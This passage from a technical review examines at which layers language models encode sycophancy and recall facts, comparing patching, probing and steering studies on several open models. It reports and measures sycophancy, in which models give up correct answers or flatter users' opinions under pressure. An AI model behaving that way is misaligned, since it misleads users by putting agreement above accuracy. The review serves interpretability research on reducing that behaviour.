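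They patched at the layer where the KL divergence peaked, reported as layer 32 in Llama and layer 27 in Qwen2.5. The paper is inconsistent about Llama's peak. In one passage it is around layer 23, while in another the divergence is negligible until about layer 24 and highest in the final layer. Layer 23 is most likely where the rise begins.

Layer 32 is Llama's last layer, followed only by the final normalisation and the unembedding, so copying its state at the last position copies the answer. If the run with the opinion was going to answer B, the patched run must also answer B, whether the opinion took effect at layer 3 or layer 30. The 47 per cent result fits this, since unpatched Llama agreed 46 to 49 per cent of the time when the user gave an opinion along with a level of expertise. In Qwen2.5, at most one of the 28 layers came after the patch.

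Patching at every layer would be much more informative. Suppose that copying the state at the answer position from the opinion run has no effect up to layer 12, half its full effect at layer 17 and its full effect from layer 22. The opinion's influence would then have reached that position between layers 12 and 22. Patching the opinion's own tokens would show by which layer their information has moved to later positions, since changing them after that has no effect. Without such a sweep, the evidence for a turn near layer 18 in Llama is correlational and comes from the logit lens.

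### Attention heads compared with whole layers

If later positions pick up the user's view through attention, the attention heads may be a better target than the residual stream. Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) tested this on Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.2 3B in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*. They asked the models questions from TruthfulQA and replied to each answer with a mild challenge, such as "I don't think that's right, are you sure?" Their sycophancy rate is the share of correct first answers that became incorrect after the challenge.

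In Gemma 3, linear probes trained to tell sycophantic replies from steadfast ones were most accurate at layer 15 of the residual stream (99.6 per cent) and around layer 10 for the MLP outputs (97.3 per cent). These layers are at fractional depths of 0.45 and 0.30 in the 34-layer model. Accuracy was already high in the early layers, however, so it is unclear what the probes detected. A sycophantic reply often opens with "You are absolutely correct to question me!", and the probes may have learned to recognise an apology if their inputs included information from that opening. The paper doesn't say which token's activations they used. Probes on the attention heads were highly accurate only for a small group of heads in the middle layers.

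They then steered along the directions the probes had learned:

| Steering | Gemma 3 4B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Instruction to stay truthful | 40.7% | 37.5% |
| Attention heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| MLP output | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Residual stream | 41.2% | 44.2% |
| Random direction, heads | 45.1% | 42.7% |
| Random direction, MLP | 42.6% | 44.7% |

In Llama 3.2, steering the attention heads halved the sycophancy rate, while steering the MLP output or the residual stream did no better than a random direction. The result for Gemma is much weaker. The published percentages fit a test set of 164 questions. If that was its size, Gemma gave up 35 of 86 correct answers without steering and 31 of 90 with it, a difference that could easily be chance. On the same assumption, Llama went from 44 of 85 to 21 of 84, which is hard to explain by chance.

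On two other sets of questions, steering the heads reduced the rate by 1 to 8 percentage points. On one of them, MMLU, Llama's rate was slightly lower with a plain instruction (58.3 per cent) than with steering (58.8 per cent).

The comparison doesn't show that the residual stream is a bad place to steer sycophancy, because Genadi and colleagues steered many heads at once but only one residual-stream layer at a time. They used probe accuracy to choose where to steer, and a sweep across layers might have found a better one. Heads write their output to the residual stream, so a suitable vector there should be able to imitate part of the effect of steering them. Steering more layers doesn't always help, though. When they steered four MLP layers of Llama together, accuracy on the first answer, before any challenge, fell from 51.8 to 41.5 per cent.

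### Do layers 24 and 28 control sycophancy?

A second steering study, *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (Nguyen, Kamruzzaman and colleagues, 2026), found its best layers much nearer the output. The researchers took 285 MMLU questions and added a fictitious expert who asserted a wrong answer, testing each question with all three possible wrong answers. They tested Qwen3 8B and the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.0 8B and Llama 3.1 8B.

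To build their vector, they used integrated gradients to score each prompt token by how much it pushed the model towards its chosen answer. They replaced the five highest-scoring tokens with blanks, recorded how the state at the last position changed, and averaged this difference over up to 50 sycophantic prompts. To steer, they added a multiple of the vector to the state and scaled the result back to the state's original length. They tried five layers (12, 16, 20, 24 and 28) at four strengths and kept the combination with the lowest sycophancy rate. The selected layer was 24 for Qwen3 and Llama 3.0 Instruct, and 28 for the other three models.

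Steering lowered sycophancy in all 30 combinations of model and prompt format. The largest drop was from 96.1 to 25.1 per cent, in Llama 3.0 Instruct. The lowest rates after steering were 25.3 per cent in Qwen3 and 24.3 per cent in both Llama 3.0 base and Llama 3.1 Instruct. Nguyen, Kamruzzaman and colleagues suggest that steering brings the models to a similar internal state in which deference is largely suppressed.

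A less welcome explanation is that the steered models were guessing. Each question appears three times, once with each wrong claim. A model that ignores the claim gives the same answer each time. If that answer is right, it never matches the claim, and if it is wrong, it matches exactly once in three. The expected rate is therefore

```
sycophancy rate = (1 − accuracy) / 3
```

By this formula, a model that ignored the expert would score 13 per cent if it answered 60 per cent of the questions correctly, and 25 per cent if it answered at chance level, which is 25 per cent accuracy with four options. No published combination falls below 24.3 per cent, and that figure occurs three times across two models, which could happen if both always chose the same letter. Other mixtures of deference and accuracy could also produce 25 per cent, and the paper does not report accuracy after steering, which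 would show which explanation is right.

The method makes this kind of damage plausible. The vector points from the state without the influential words to the state with them, so adding it should strengthen the expert's influence, yet sycophancy fell. The chosen strengths were 5 and 7. If the vector were half as long as the state and at right angles to it, then at a strength of 7, 92 per cent of the steered state's squared length would come from a vector that is the same for every prompt. The search did not guard against losing the question, and the model has little chance to recover after a late layer. Layers 24 and 28 may be where this vector most effectively erases the prompt.

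### Layer 15 in free text

In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) steered at every layer of three models whose developers publish checkpoints from several stages of training: SmolLM3 3B, OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B, which is built on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. Their CAA vectors came from 450 pairs in which a user describes their background and views and asks a question about them. They measured steering strength in standard deviations of the activations along the vector, to make strengths comparable between layers. To limit damage from steering, they excluded any setting that more than halved the total probability of answering A or B.

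They considered two ways of choosing a layer from answers to 300 further questions. The first, like Raj's rule, takes the layer with the largest total shift, measured here as the change in the log-odds of the sycophantic answer. The second takes the layer where the weaker of the two steering directions has the largest effect. They also steered free-text answers to 20 prompts at every third layer and used an OpenAI model to score the answers for sycophancy. Fractional depths are in brackets.

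| Model | Layers | Largest total shift | Best weaker direction | Largest free-text effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 36 | 15 (0.43) | 16 (0.46) | 15 (0.43) |
| OLMo 3 7B | 32 | 13 (0.42) | 26 (0.84) | 15 (0.48) |
| Tülu 3 8B | 32 | 12 (0.39) | 28 (0.90) | 15 (0.48) |

For Tülu 3, changing the rule for choosing the best layer moved the choice by 16 layers, although the model, vectors and steered runs stayed the same. Steering at layer 12 could lower the average probability of the sycophantic answer from 0.79 to about 0.60 but could raise it only to 0.81. Steering at layer 28 gave a more balanced but narrower range, from about 0.73 to 0.82. In free text, steering at the late layers worked poorly.

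At the layers with the largest shift, much of the apparent effect on sycophancy was a change in how readily the models said "Agree". Two hundred of the 300 questions offered "Agree" and "Disagree" as the options, and Yang and colleagues found that strong steering made the models more likely to say "Agree" even when "Disagree" matched the user's view. Suppose that a model gives the sycophantic answer with probability 0.80 on both kinds of question, and that steering adds 2 to the log-odds of "Agree". The probability of a sycophantic answer rises to 0.97 where agreeing is sycophantic and falls to 0.35 where disagreeing is. The average drops to 0.66, and a push of the same size towards "Disagree" gives the same average, so steering in either direction seems to reduce sycophancy.

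This might also explain why Panickssery and colleagues' vector lowered the multiple-choice score in both directions. It also means a rule that adds two effects together can favour a layer where the vector mainly controls a word.

In the free-text test, which doesn't have this problem, steering had the largest effect at layer 15 in all three models. However, the nearest layers tested were 12 and 18, so the true peak could be a layer or two away, and 20 prompts are too few to separate layers with similar effects. At the layers chosen using the A/B test, adding the vector raised the judge's score (0 to 100) from 23.0 to 49.5 in SmolLM3 (layer 15) and from 21.5 to 41.8 in Tülu 3 (layer 12). In OLMo 3, the score rose only from 27.2 to 28.0 at layer 13, but it rose more at layer 15. Random vectors of the same strength at layer 15 had no effect distinguishable from noise.

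In the published layer-by-layer results, the total shift at layer 20 is less than half the maximum in all three models. These results don't support the claim, in an appendix to the paper, that steering is strongest around layer 20 in each model.

### Sycophancy layers across studies

The next table compares these results with the sycophancy layers from earlier sections. Layers are numbered from 0, and I/T marks an instruction-tuned model where a study includes both versions. The entries for Wang and colleagues and Genadi and colleagues are layers where sycophancy could be detected, and the rest are steering layers.

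| Model | Study | What the test measured | Method | Layer | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Wang and colleagues | Accepting a user's wrong answer | Logit lens | 18 | 0.58 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Raj | Opinion agreement | CAA, A/B | 16 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Azizi and colleagues | Correcting misconceptions | Flat vector, three layers tested | 14 | 0.45 |
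| Llama 3.1 8B | Hundia and colleagues | Multiple-choice sycophancy | CAA, adding only | 20 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and I/T | Nguyen, Kamruzzaman and colleagues | Accepting an expert's wrong answer | Attribution vector, five layers tested | 28 | 0.90 |
| Tülu 3 8B (Llama 3.1 base) | Yang and colleagues | Opinion agreement | CAA, A/B, largest shift | 12 | 0.39 |
| Tülu 3 8B (Llama 3.1 base) | Yang and colleagues | Mixed free-text requests | CAA, every third layer | 15 | 0.48 |
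| Llama 3.0 8B, base | Nguyen, Kamruzzaman and colleagues | Accepting an expert's wrong answer | Attribution vector | 28 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3.0 8B, I/T | Nguyen, Kamruzzaman and colleagues | Accepting an expert's wrong answer | Attribution vector | 24 | 0.77 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | Raj | Opinion agreement | CAA, A/B | 12 | 0.39 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | Wang and colleagues | Accepting a user's wrong answer | Logit lens | 21 | 0.78 |
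| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | Raj | Opinion agreement | CAA, A/B | 18 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | Azizi and colleagues | Correcting misconceptions | Flat vector | 14 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3 8B (36 layers) | Nguyen, Kamruzzaman and colleagues | Accepting an expert's wrong answer | Attribution vector | 24 | 0.69 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Raj | Opinion agreement | CAA, A/B | 13 | 0.42 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Azizi and colleagues | Correcting misconceptions | Flat vector | 19 | 0.61 |
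| SmolLM3 3B | Yang and colleagues | Opinions and free text | CAA, both tests | 15 | 0.43 |
| OLMo 3 7B | Yang and colleagues | Opinion agreement | CAA, A/B, largest shift | 13 | 0.42 |
| OLMo 3 7B | Yang and colleagues | Mixed free-text requests | CAA, every third layer | 15 | 0.48 |
| Gemma 3 4B | Genadi and colleagues | Giving up a correct answer | Linear probe | 15 | 0.45 |

Five of these studies used a model built on the Llama 3.1 8B base, so the differences between their layers can't come from the architecture. With one layer from each study (12, 14, 16, 20 and 28, using the A/B result for Tülu 3), the average gap between two studies is 7.6 layers, or 0.25 of the model's depth. The average gap between different models within one study is 0.16 of depth for Raj, 0.11 for Azizi and colleagues, 0.11 for Nguyen, Kamruzzaman and colleagues, and 0.03 for Yang and colleagues. The layer therefore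 varies more between studies of one base model than between different models within a study.

The size of that gap depends heavily on the two weakest results. Without layer 28, where steering may have destroyed the answers, the average gap falls to 0.14. Without layer 20 as well, which won by a single test question, it falls to 0.09, and the remaining results are all between layers 12 and 16. Their agreement isn't fully independent, since Azizi and colleagues could choose only between layers 10, 14 and 16. But layer 15 for Tülu 3 in free text is in the same range, so layers 12 to 16 would be a sensible place to start with a model of this kind.

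Sycophancy sits deeper in Qwen2.5 than in Llama 3.1, as a fraction of total depth, in all three studies that include both models. The difference is 0.20 in Wang and colleagues, 0.15 in Raj and 0.07 in Azizi and colleagues. In both models, Raj's steering layer comes two or three layers before the point where the preference turns, as one might expect if the added vector has to pass through a few more layers to take effect.

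### Opinion agreement, retraction and praise

Some of the disagreement may arise because the tests measure different behaviours. A model can please the user by agreeing with a political opinion, praising weak work or giving up a correct answer under pressure, but only the last requires it to abandon something it got right.

Training can move these behaviours in opposite directions. Yang and colleagues ran three benchmarks on each model, from the base version, which has only learned to predict text, to the finished assistant. The last column averages scores for several forms of social sycophancy, such as validating the user's feelings and accepting the assumptions in a question.

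| Model | Gives up a correct answer | Agrees with an opinion | Social sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% → 42.6% | 71.4% → 91.7% | 41.2% → 74.5% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% → 67.9% | 71.6% → 93.5% | 52.9% → 86.8% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% → 45.7% | 72.1% → 93.5% | 47.5% → 74.0% |

All three finished models gave up correct answers less often than their base versions, but were much more likely to agree with opinions and validate the user. A single underlying tendency would not easily produce this pattern, although the base models' scores are less reliable because these models often produce malformed answers. Most of the rise in social sycophancy had appeared by the end of training on example conversations, before the models were trained on preferences between answers.

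How often a model gives up a correct answer when challenged also depends on the subject. The finished SmolLM3 did so in 25 per cent of challenges on mathematics questions and 80 per cent of those on medical questions. A layer found with such a test may therefore reflect how secure the model's knowledge is as much as its deference.

Sycophancy also depends on who suggests the wrong answer, but two studies of Qwen2.5 conflict on whether the user or a third-party expert has more influence. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the model agreed with a wrong answer 40 per cent of the time when the user claimed to be an expert and 34 per cent when the prompt attributed the answer to an expert in the third person. Feng and colleagues found the opposite. Among questions that Qwen2.5 had answered correctly, it accepted a wrong answer 84 per cent of the time when the prompt used wording such as "A Stanford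 professor suggests", and 38 per cent when the user suggested it. The two experiments used different questions and wording, so sycophancy towards an authority may vary too much to assign to a single layer.

Some evidence suggests that different kinds of sycophancy share a component. Yang and colleagues built their vectors only from opinion questions, but tested them on the 20 free-text prompts, five each on opinions, weak work that the user wants praised, false beliefs and dubious plans. Adding the vector in SmolLM3 raised the sycophancy score on 14 prompts and lowered it on none, so at least nine of the increases were on prompts that didn't concern opinions. In Tülu 3, 11 scores rose, at least six of them on such prompts.

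Resisting pressure seems partly separate from being accurate. Genadi and colleagues compared their sycophancy directions in Gemma 3 with directions for truthfulness. The two pointed slightly away from each other, with an average cosine of −0.22, and shared about a third of their 32 most informative heads. Steering for truthfulness made the model's first and second answers more accurate but hardly changed how often it gave in to pressure.

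None of these studies swept the layers of one model separately for each kind of sycophancy. An experimenter could build one vector from opinion questions, another from retracted answers and a third from undeserved praise, then test each vector on all three behaviours at every layer. If the same layers worked best for all three, the differences in the table would mostly be due to method. If the best layers differed by behaviour, there would be no single best layer for steering sycophancy, even within one model.

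## At what depth do different models recall facts?

Most evidence on where models retrieve facts comes from causal tracing, because recalling a fact has no opposite from which to build a steering vector. Early work on GPT models pointed to MLP modules in the early and middle layers. A 2025 comparison of 17 models concluded that Qwen models rely on early attention instead. Later tracing partly supports this conclusion, but early attention in Qwen models seems to work alongside the MLPs. Nobody has shown that architecture causes the difference between Qwen and GPT models.

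### Causal tracing on one prompt

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) traced facts by running a model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should continue with "Seattle".

1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally. The experimenter saves every internal state and the probability of "Seattle".
2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle". The noise has three times the standard deviation of the model's token embeddings. The rest of the prompt stays intact, so the model can still tell that a place should follow, but not which landmark the prompt is about.
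3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but the experimenter puts back one saved state, at one layer and one token position. The model computes everything after that as usual.

Two differences summarise the result:

```
total effect    = P(clean) − P(corrupted)
indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted)
```

Suppose the probability of "Seattle" is 0.60 in the clean run, 0.05 in the corrupted run and 0.35 in the restored run. The total effect is 0.55 and the indirect effect is 0.30, so restoring that single state recovers just over half of the probability lost to the noise. Repeating the restored run for every layer and position shows which states matter.

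Meng and colleagues did this for 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model, already knew. Noise reduced the average probability of the right answer from 27.0 to 8.5 per cent. The map had two active sites. One was at the last token of the prompt, in the final layers, where restoring a state largely restores the answer itself. The other, a new finding, was at the last token of the subject, where restoring the state at layer 15 (a fractional depth of 0.32) raised the probability by 8.7 percentage points.

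They then restored the outputs of attention and MLP modules separately. Restoring a single module had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time, which makes the depths approximate. At the last subject token, MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, with the peak centred on layer 17 (0.36), while attention outputs recovered only 1.6. At the last token of the prompt, attention mattered more, with its peak centred on layer 32 (0.68).

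Meng and colleagues also tested whether the effect of the restored states depended on later MLPs. In this test, called severing, they restored a state at the last subject token but held the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. States from the lowest layers lost their effect, while states from higher layers kept most of theirs. Severing attention instead did not produce this pattern. They concluded that the middle MLPs retrieve stored facts about the subject and that attention later copies the result to the end of the prompt.

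Some names are exceptions to the averages. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive token was "Windows", not "Player", and for "Mitsubishi Electric" it was part of "Mitsubishi".

### How the answer reaches the end of the prompt

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) traced how information moves from the subject of a prompt to the answer in GPT-2 XL and the 28-layer GPT-J. It used about 1,200 prompts per model, such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the models complete with "Apple".

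They first applied the logit lens at the last subject token. For "Iron Man", the state at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL decoded to words such as "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". They then counted how many of the 50 highest-scoring tokens appeared in Wikipedia passages about the subject. This share rose through the layers to nearly 50 per cent. Removing the output of ten consecutive early MLPs in GPT-2 XL cut the share by about 88 per cent, while removing attention outputs cut it by less than 30 per cent.

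Next, they stopped the last position from attending to the subject over a band of layers. In the middle and upper layers, this lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60 per cent. Blocking attention to the other words lowered it by 35 to 45 per cent, with the largest effect at earlier layers. The last position therefore seems to receive information about the relation ("owned by") before information about the subject.

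Attention also helps to select the answer. In GPT-2 XL, the output of at least one layer's attention module at the last position decoded to the model's eventual answer in 68.2 per cent of prompts, compared with 31.3 per cent for MLPs. That answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's hidden state, so attention did more than copy the top-ranked item.

On this account, recalling one fact involves early MLPs at the subject and later attention at the end of the prompt, so the phrase "the layer where a model recalls facts" is ambiguous unless the writer specifies which of these is meant.

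### Tracing facts in 17 models

Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated these tests on five GPT models, three Llama models, five Qwen2.5 models and four of the smaller models that DeepSeek distilled from its reasoning model R1. They used 100 prompts from Meng and colleagues' CounterFact dataset and kept only facts that the models recalled correctly.

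The main results come from four small models. In GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2 1B, restoring early MLP outputs at the last subject token had a large effect, as in the earlier work. In Qwen2.5 1.5B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, early attention outputs also had a large effect.

To measure how concentrated these effects were, Choe and colleagues used the Gini coefficient, better known as a measure of income inequality:

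```
G = Σᵢ Σⱼ | AIEᵢ − AIEⱼ | / ( 2L · Σᵢ AIEᵢ )
```

AIEᵢ is the average indirect effect at layer i (after normalisation), and L is the number of layers. G is 0 if every layer contributes equally, and 27/28, or 0.96, if a single layer of a 28-layer model accounts for the whole effect. In the Qwen and DeepSeek models, the attention effect was concentrated in what the paper calls the fourth layer, at a fractional depth of 0.11 or 0.15, depending on whether that means layer 3 or layer 4. G measures how unevenly the effects are spread across layers, not how large they are, so this result doesn't show that attention matters more than the MLPs.

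### Why severing and restoration disagreed

If early attention were essential in Qwen, severing it should have removed much of the recovered probability. Choe and colleagues severed the layers where each module's effect was most concentrated and measured how far the average indirect effect fell:

| Model | Layers | Fall after severing attention | Fall after severing MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 31.3% | 69.5% |
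| Llama 3.2 1B | 16 | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28 | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 28 | −0.1% | 83.6% |

By this test, all four models depend mainly on MLPs, and attention matters least in the two models where restoration had made it look important. Choe and colleagues suggest that when one attention route is blocked, information can still travel by another, but that there is no alternative to a blocked MLP.

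The design of the test could also explain the conflict. Suppose the subject is "Space Needle" and both words are corrupted with noise. A severing run restores the state only at the last subject token, "Needle", so "Space" stays corrupted. Later attention modules read that corrupted word whether or not the experimenter severs them, so freezing their output may change little. In a restoration run, the experimenter pastes in an attention output from the clean run, where both words are intact, and this can carry information about "Space" to the position of "Needle". A large restoration effect is therefore compatible with a small severing effect. If this is right, severing attention should matter more when the subject is a single token, but Choe and colleagues did not report that test.

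They tried a more direct intervention instead, adapted from Geva and colleagues. This knockout test sets the attention or MLP outputs at the last subject token to zero over five consecutive layers. The experimenter then takes the 50 highest-scoring tokens and counts those that are close in meaning to words from Wikipedia passages about the subject:

```
objects rate = 100 × (number of related tokens) / 50
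```

If 20 of the 50 tokens are related, the rate is 40%. A token counts as related if a separate language model gives it a similarity of at least 0.7 to one of the Wikipedia words. This cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, because "combat" and "fight" pass at 0.71 but "movie" and "cinema" fail at 0.68.

Choe and colleagues found that removing early MLP outputs sharply lowered the objects rate in GPT-2 XL and Llama 3.2 1B, while removing early attention outputs did so in the two Qwen-based models. The paper plots these drops but doesn't give their sizes, so we can't tell from the knockout test how much more one module contributes than the other.

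It also doesn't show that attention stores the facts. Without early attention at "Needle", the model may never connect that word with "Space", and would then fail to identify the landmark even if MLPs stored all the model's facts about it. Choe and colleagues partly addressed this by repeating the restoration test on 100 prompts with single-token subjects. Early attention still stood out in the Qwen-based models, so joining the parts of a name can't be the whole explanation. However, they did not repeat the knockout test on those prompts.

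The appendix results for other models are less tidy:

| Model | Early modules with a clear restoration effect | Early modules whose removal lowered the objects rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | MLP | MLP |
| Llama 3.2 3B | MLP | Attention |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, 3B, 7B and 14B | Attention and MLP | Attention in most |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Attention and MLP | Inconsistent |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Attention and MLP | Attention and MLP |
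| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | MLP | MLP |

GPT-2 Large also showed a clear early attention effect in the restoration test, and at least one Llama model showed it under knockout. Most of the larger Qwen models used both kinds of module.

### Is architecture the cause?

Choe and colleagues describe the difference as architectural, but they could not find the feature responsible. They compared MLP width, number of attention heads, use of shared key-value heads, and tokenisers. Qwen2.5 1.5B relies on early attention, while Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B do not, yet its MLP width (8,960) falls between theirs (8,192 and 14,336). Counting attention heads across all layers, the GPT and Llama models that rely on MLPs have more than Qwen2.5 1.5B (336) but fewer than Qwen2.5 14B (1,920). Llama and Qwen models both use shared key-value heads. Choe and colleagues conclude that the pattern probably comes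 from several design choices interacting with training.

Three of the distilled DeepSeek models are Qwen2.5 models with further training, and one is a Llama model with further training. In the restoration test, each resembled the model it was built from, so the extra training doesn't seem to have changed where recall happens. Eight of the 17 models therefore descend from Qwen2.5, and their agreement shouldn't be counted as eight independent results. A distilled model keeps both its parent's architecture and most of its parent's original training, so this comparison can't separate their effects. Training the Qwen2.5 and Llama architectures from scratch on the same text would show whether architecture alone makes a difference.

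Before 2025, Meng and colleagues had already seen more of an early attention effect in GPT-J and the 44-layer GPT-NeoX than in GPT-2 XL. They suggested that a model with fewer layers has to gather the parts of a name in just one or two layers. Choe and colleagues found no clear early attention effect in GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Medium or Llama 3.2 3B, which have 12, 24 and 28 layers, so the number of layers can't be the only factor.

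Some of the differences between models may come from the measure itself. An indirect effect is a difference in probability, so it can be larger when the model starts out confident. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) warns that tracing tends to give sharper maps for facts the model is sure of. Dividing the indirect effect by the total effect would make models easier to compare, as would checking that the noise disrupts each model to a similar degree.

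### Larger models and other designs

Two further studies found early attention effects in Qwen models. *Balancing Knowledge Updates* (2025) traced facts in Qwen2.5 7B and found that attention had its strongest effect in roughly layers 1 to 5, at the middle and last subject tokens. The paper treats both attention and the MLPs as places where facts are stored.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* traced factual recall in four models, including a Qwen model and Dream, a diffusion model that fills in masked words instead of always writing from left to right. In all four, the main early site was the MLPs at the last subject token. Qwen and Dream also had a smaller early attention effect. Dream's developers started from Qwen's weights, so this effect seems to have survived the change in how the model generates text. The study supports an extra role for attention in Qwen, but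 not the stronger claim that attention matters more than the MLPs.

*Too Late to Recall* (2025) suggests that the contrast between families is even smaller. It used attribution patching, a faster approximation of activation patching, and found early effects from both attention and MLPs at the subject in every language model it tested. It also tested LLaVA models, which add image input to an existing language model. When the subject was given as a picture, effects appeared only at the later site, at the end of the prompt. In Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5-VL 7B, which also accept images, effects appeared at both sites. The depth at which a model recalls a fact can therefore depend on whether the subject is given as text or as an image.

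Mamba is a stronger test of architecture because it has neither attention nor MLP modules. Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, compared Mamba-2.8b with Pythia-2.8b, a transformer of similar size. They corrupted each prompt by replacing the subject instead of adding noise, because noise can put a model into states that no real text would produce. For "Michael Jordan professionally played", the corrupted prompt named Pelé, so the answer changed from basketball to soccer. They divided each indirect effect by the total effect, which gives a score of 1 when a restored state fully recovers the original answer.

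Across 400 facts, restoring a state in Mamba helped recall at the same two sites as in a transformer, the last subject token and the end of the prompt. The shift from the first site to the second was abrupt. Up to layer 46 of 64 (counting from 1), restoring a state helped mainly at the subject, and after that layer, restoring the state at the end of the prompt recovered the full answer. Sen Sharma and colleagues found this division sharper in Mamba than in Pythia.

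Mamba's state-space module mattered only at the later site, much like attention in GPT models, but no Mamba component specialised in the early site as MLPs do in transformers. The projection that writes each Mamba layer's output back to the residual stream had the largest role at both sites.

The next table gives the approximate depths, with layers numbered from 0, at which models recall facts stored in their weights. The studies used different measures.

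| Model | Layers | At the subject | At the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | MLPs around layer 17 (0.36) | Attention around layer 32 (0.68) |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 28 | Attention at layer 3 or 4 (0.11 or 0.15) | – |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | Attention at layers 1 to 5 (0.04 to 0.19) | – |
| Mamba-2.8b | 64 | Processing up to about layer 26 (0.41) | From layer 46 (0.73) |

Architecture alone is a poor predictor of where a model recalls facts. The answer reaches the end of the prompt at around 70 per cent of the depth in both GPT-2 XL and Mamba, although their architectures are very different. Qwen2.5 and Llama have similar architectures, but different modules contribute at their early sites.

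Models may also use different layers for facts supplied in the prompt than for stored facts. *What Survives When Activation Steering Is Used as Memory* (2026) tested this on Qwen2.5 1.5B and Qwen3.5 2B. Patching the subject in the question had no effect on the answer at any layer of either model. In Qwen2.5, blocking the answer position from attending to the relevant detail in the prompt removed 59 per cent of the benefit of including that detail, but only at layers 23 to 27, the last five. The test covered only seven items, so the exact figure is uncertain. Still, the results show no sign of the early lookup at the subject that tracing finds for stored facts.

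*Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) questions whether facts are stored in a single location. If they aren't, the site that tracing identifies may be sufficient but not necessary for recall.

### Why a recall layer is not a steering layer

A steering vector makes the same change to a model's activations on every prompt. This suits a tendency such as sycophancy, which the experimenter wants to shift in the same way each time, but factual recall needs a different answer for each question. For example, a vector that makes "Seattle" more likely helps the model say where the Space Needle is but makes it worse at saying where the Colosseum is.

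Averaging over many facts doesn't solve this. Suppose that an experimenter builds a CAA vector from pairs of true and false answers, and that the difference for pair i is

```
dᵢ = t + ( rᵢ − wᵢ )
```

where t is whatever all the true answers have in common, and rᵢ and wᵢ represent the particular right and wrong answers, such as Seattle and Paris. Over many varied facts, the terms in brackets tend to cancel out, and the average is close to t. Adding t might make the model more careful or less inclined to repeat a popular myth. It can't tell the model where the Space Needle is.

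Changing a stored fact takes an intervention that responds to the subject. Meng and colleagues did this with Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes the weights of one MLP. If k is the vector inside the MLP for the current token, the edit changes the module's output by

```
change = s · ( v* − W k* )
s      = ( (C⁻¹ k*)ᵀ k ) / ( (C⁻¹ k*)ᵀ k* )
```

Here k* is the vector for the chosen subject and W holds the original weights, so W k* is the module's old output for that subject. The new output, v*, carries the new fact. C describes how the vectors k vary in ordinary text. The factor s is a single number, which is 1 when k equals k* and should be close to 0 for unrelated subjects. The edit therefore acts like a steering vector applied only when the subject is the Space Needle. DoLa, a method for improving factual answers, also avoids a fixed vector, by comparing the predictions of different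 layers. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) examines whether the layer that tracing picks out is also the best one to edit.

Token position is another obstacle. Panickssery and colleagues added their vectors only after the prompt, when the model had already processed the subject. Even at the right layer, a vector added that late can't change the lookup that tracing finds at the subject token, only how the model uses the result.

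### Steering on questions of knowledge

Cui and Chen (2025), in *Painless Activation Steering*, tested steering on tendencies and knowledge in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Nous-Hermes-2 (a version of Mistral 7B) and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Their method builds vectors automatically from labelled multiple-choice questions. In one version, the model answers training questions, and the experimenter keeps those it got wrong and pairs each right answer with the model's wrong one. If the model said that the capital of France is London, the pair is the question with "Paris" and the same question with "London". The vector is the average difference in activations across all such pairs.

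The researchers chose the layer and strength on validation questions, then measured accuracy on a separate test set, repeating the process with 15 random splits. The paper reports average gains of 10.1 percentage points on ten tests of social bias, 5.2 on three tests of moral judgement and 34.8 on two alignment tests, sycophancy and TruthfulQA. The last figure can't be right as published, because the sycophancy results imply accuracy above 100 per cent for all three models. For Llama 3.1, the unsteered accuracy is 63 per cent and the largest gain is 43 points, which would make 106 per cent. On TruthfulQA, which doesn't have this problem, the most effective version of the method raised accuracy by 21 to 33 points.

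The three tests of knowledge and reasoning were OpenBookQA and ARC Challenge, which contain school-level science questions, and questions from the LSAT, a law school admission test. The table shows accuracy without steering, followed by the range of changes in percentage points across the three versions of the method.

| Model | OpenBookQA | ARC Challenge | LSAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nous-Hermes-2 Mistral 7B | 78% (+0.3 to +1.1) | 77% (−0.5 to −0.3) | 51% (+0.4 to +0.9) |
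| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 86% (0) | 82% (−1 to 0) | 46% (+1 to +3) |
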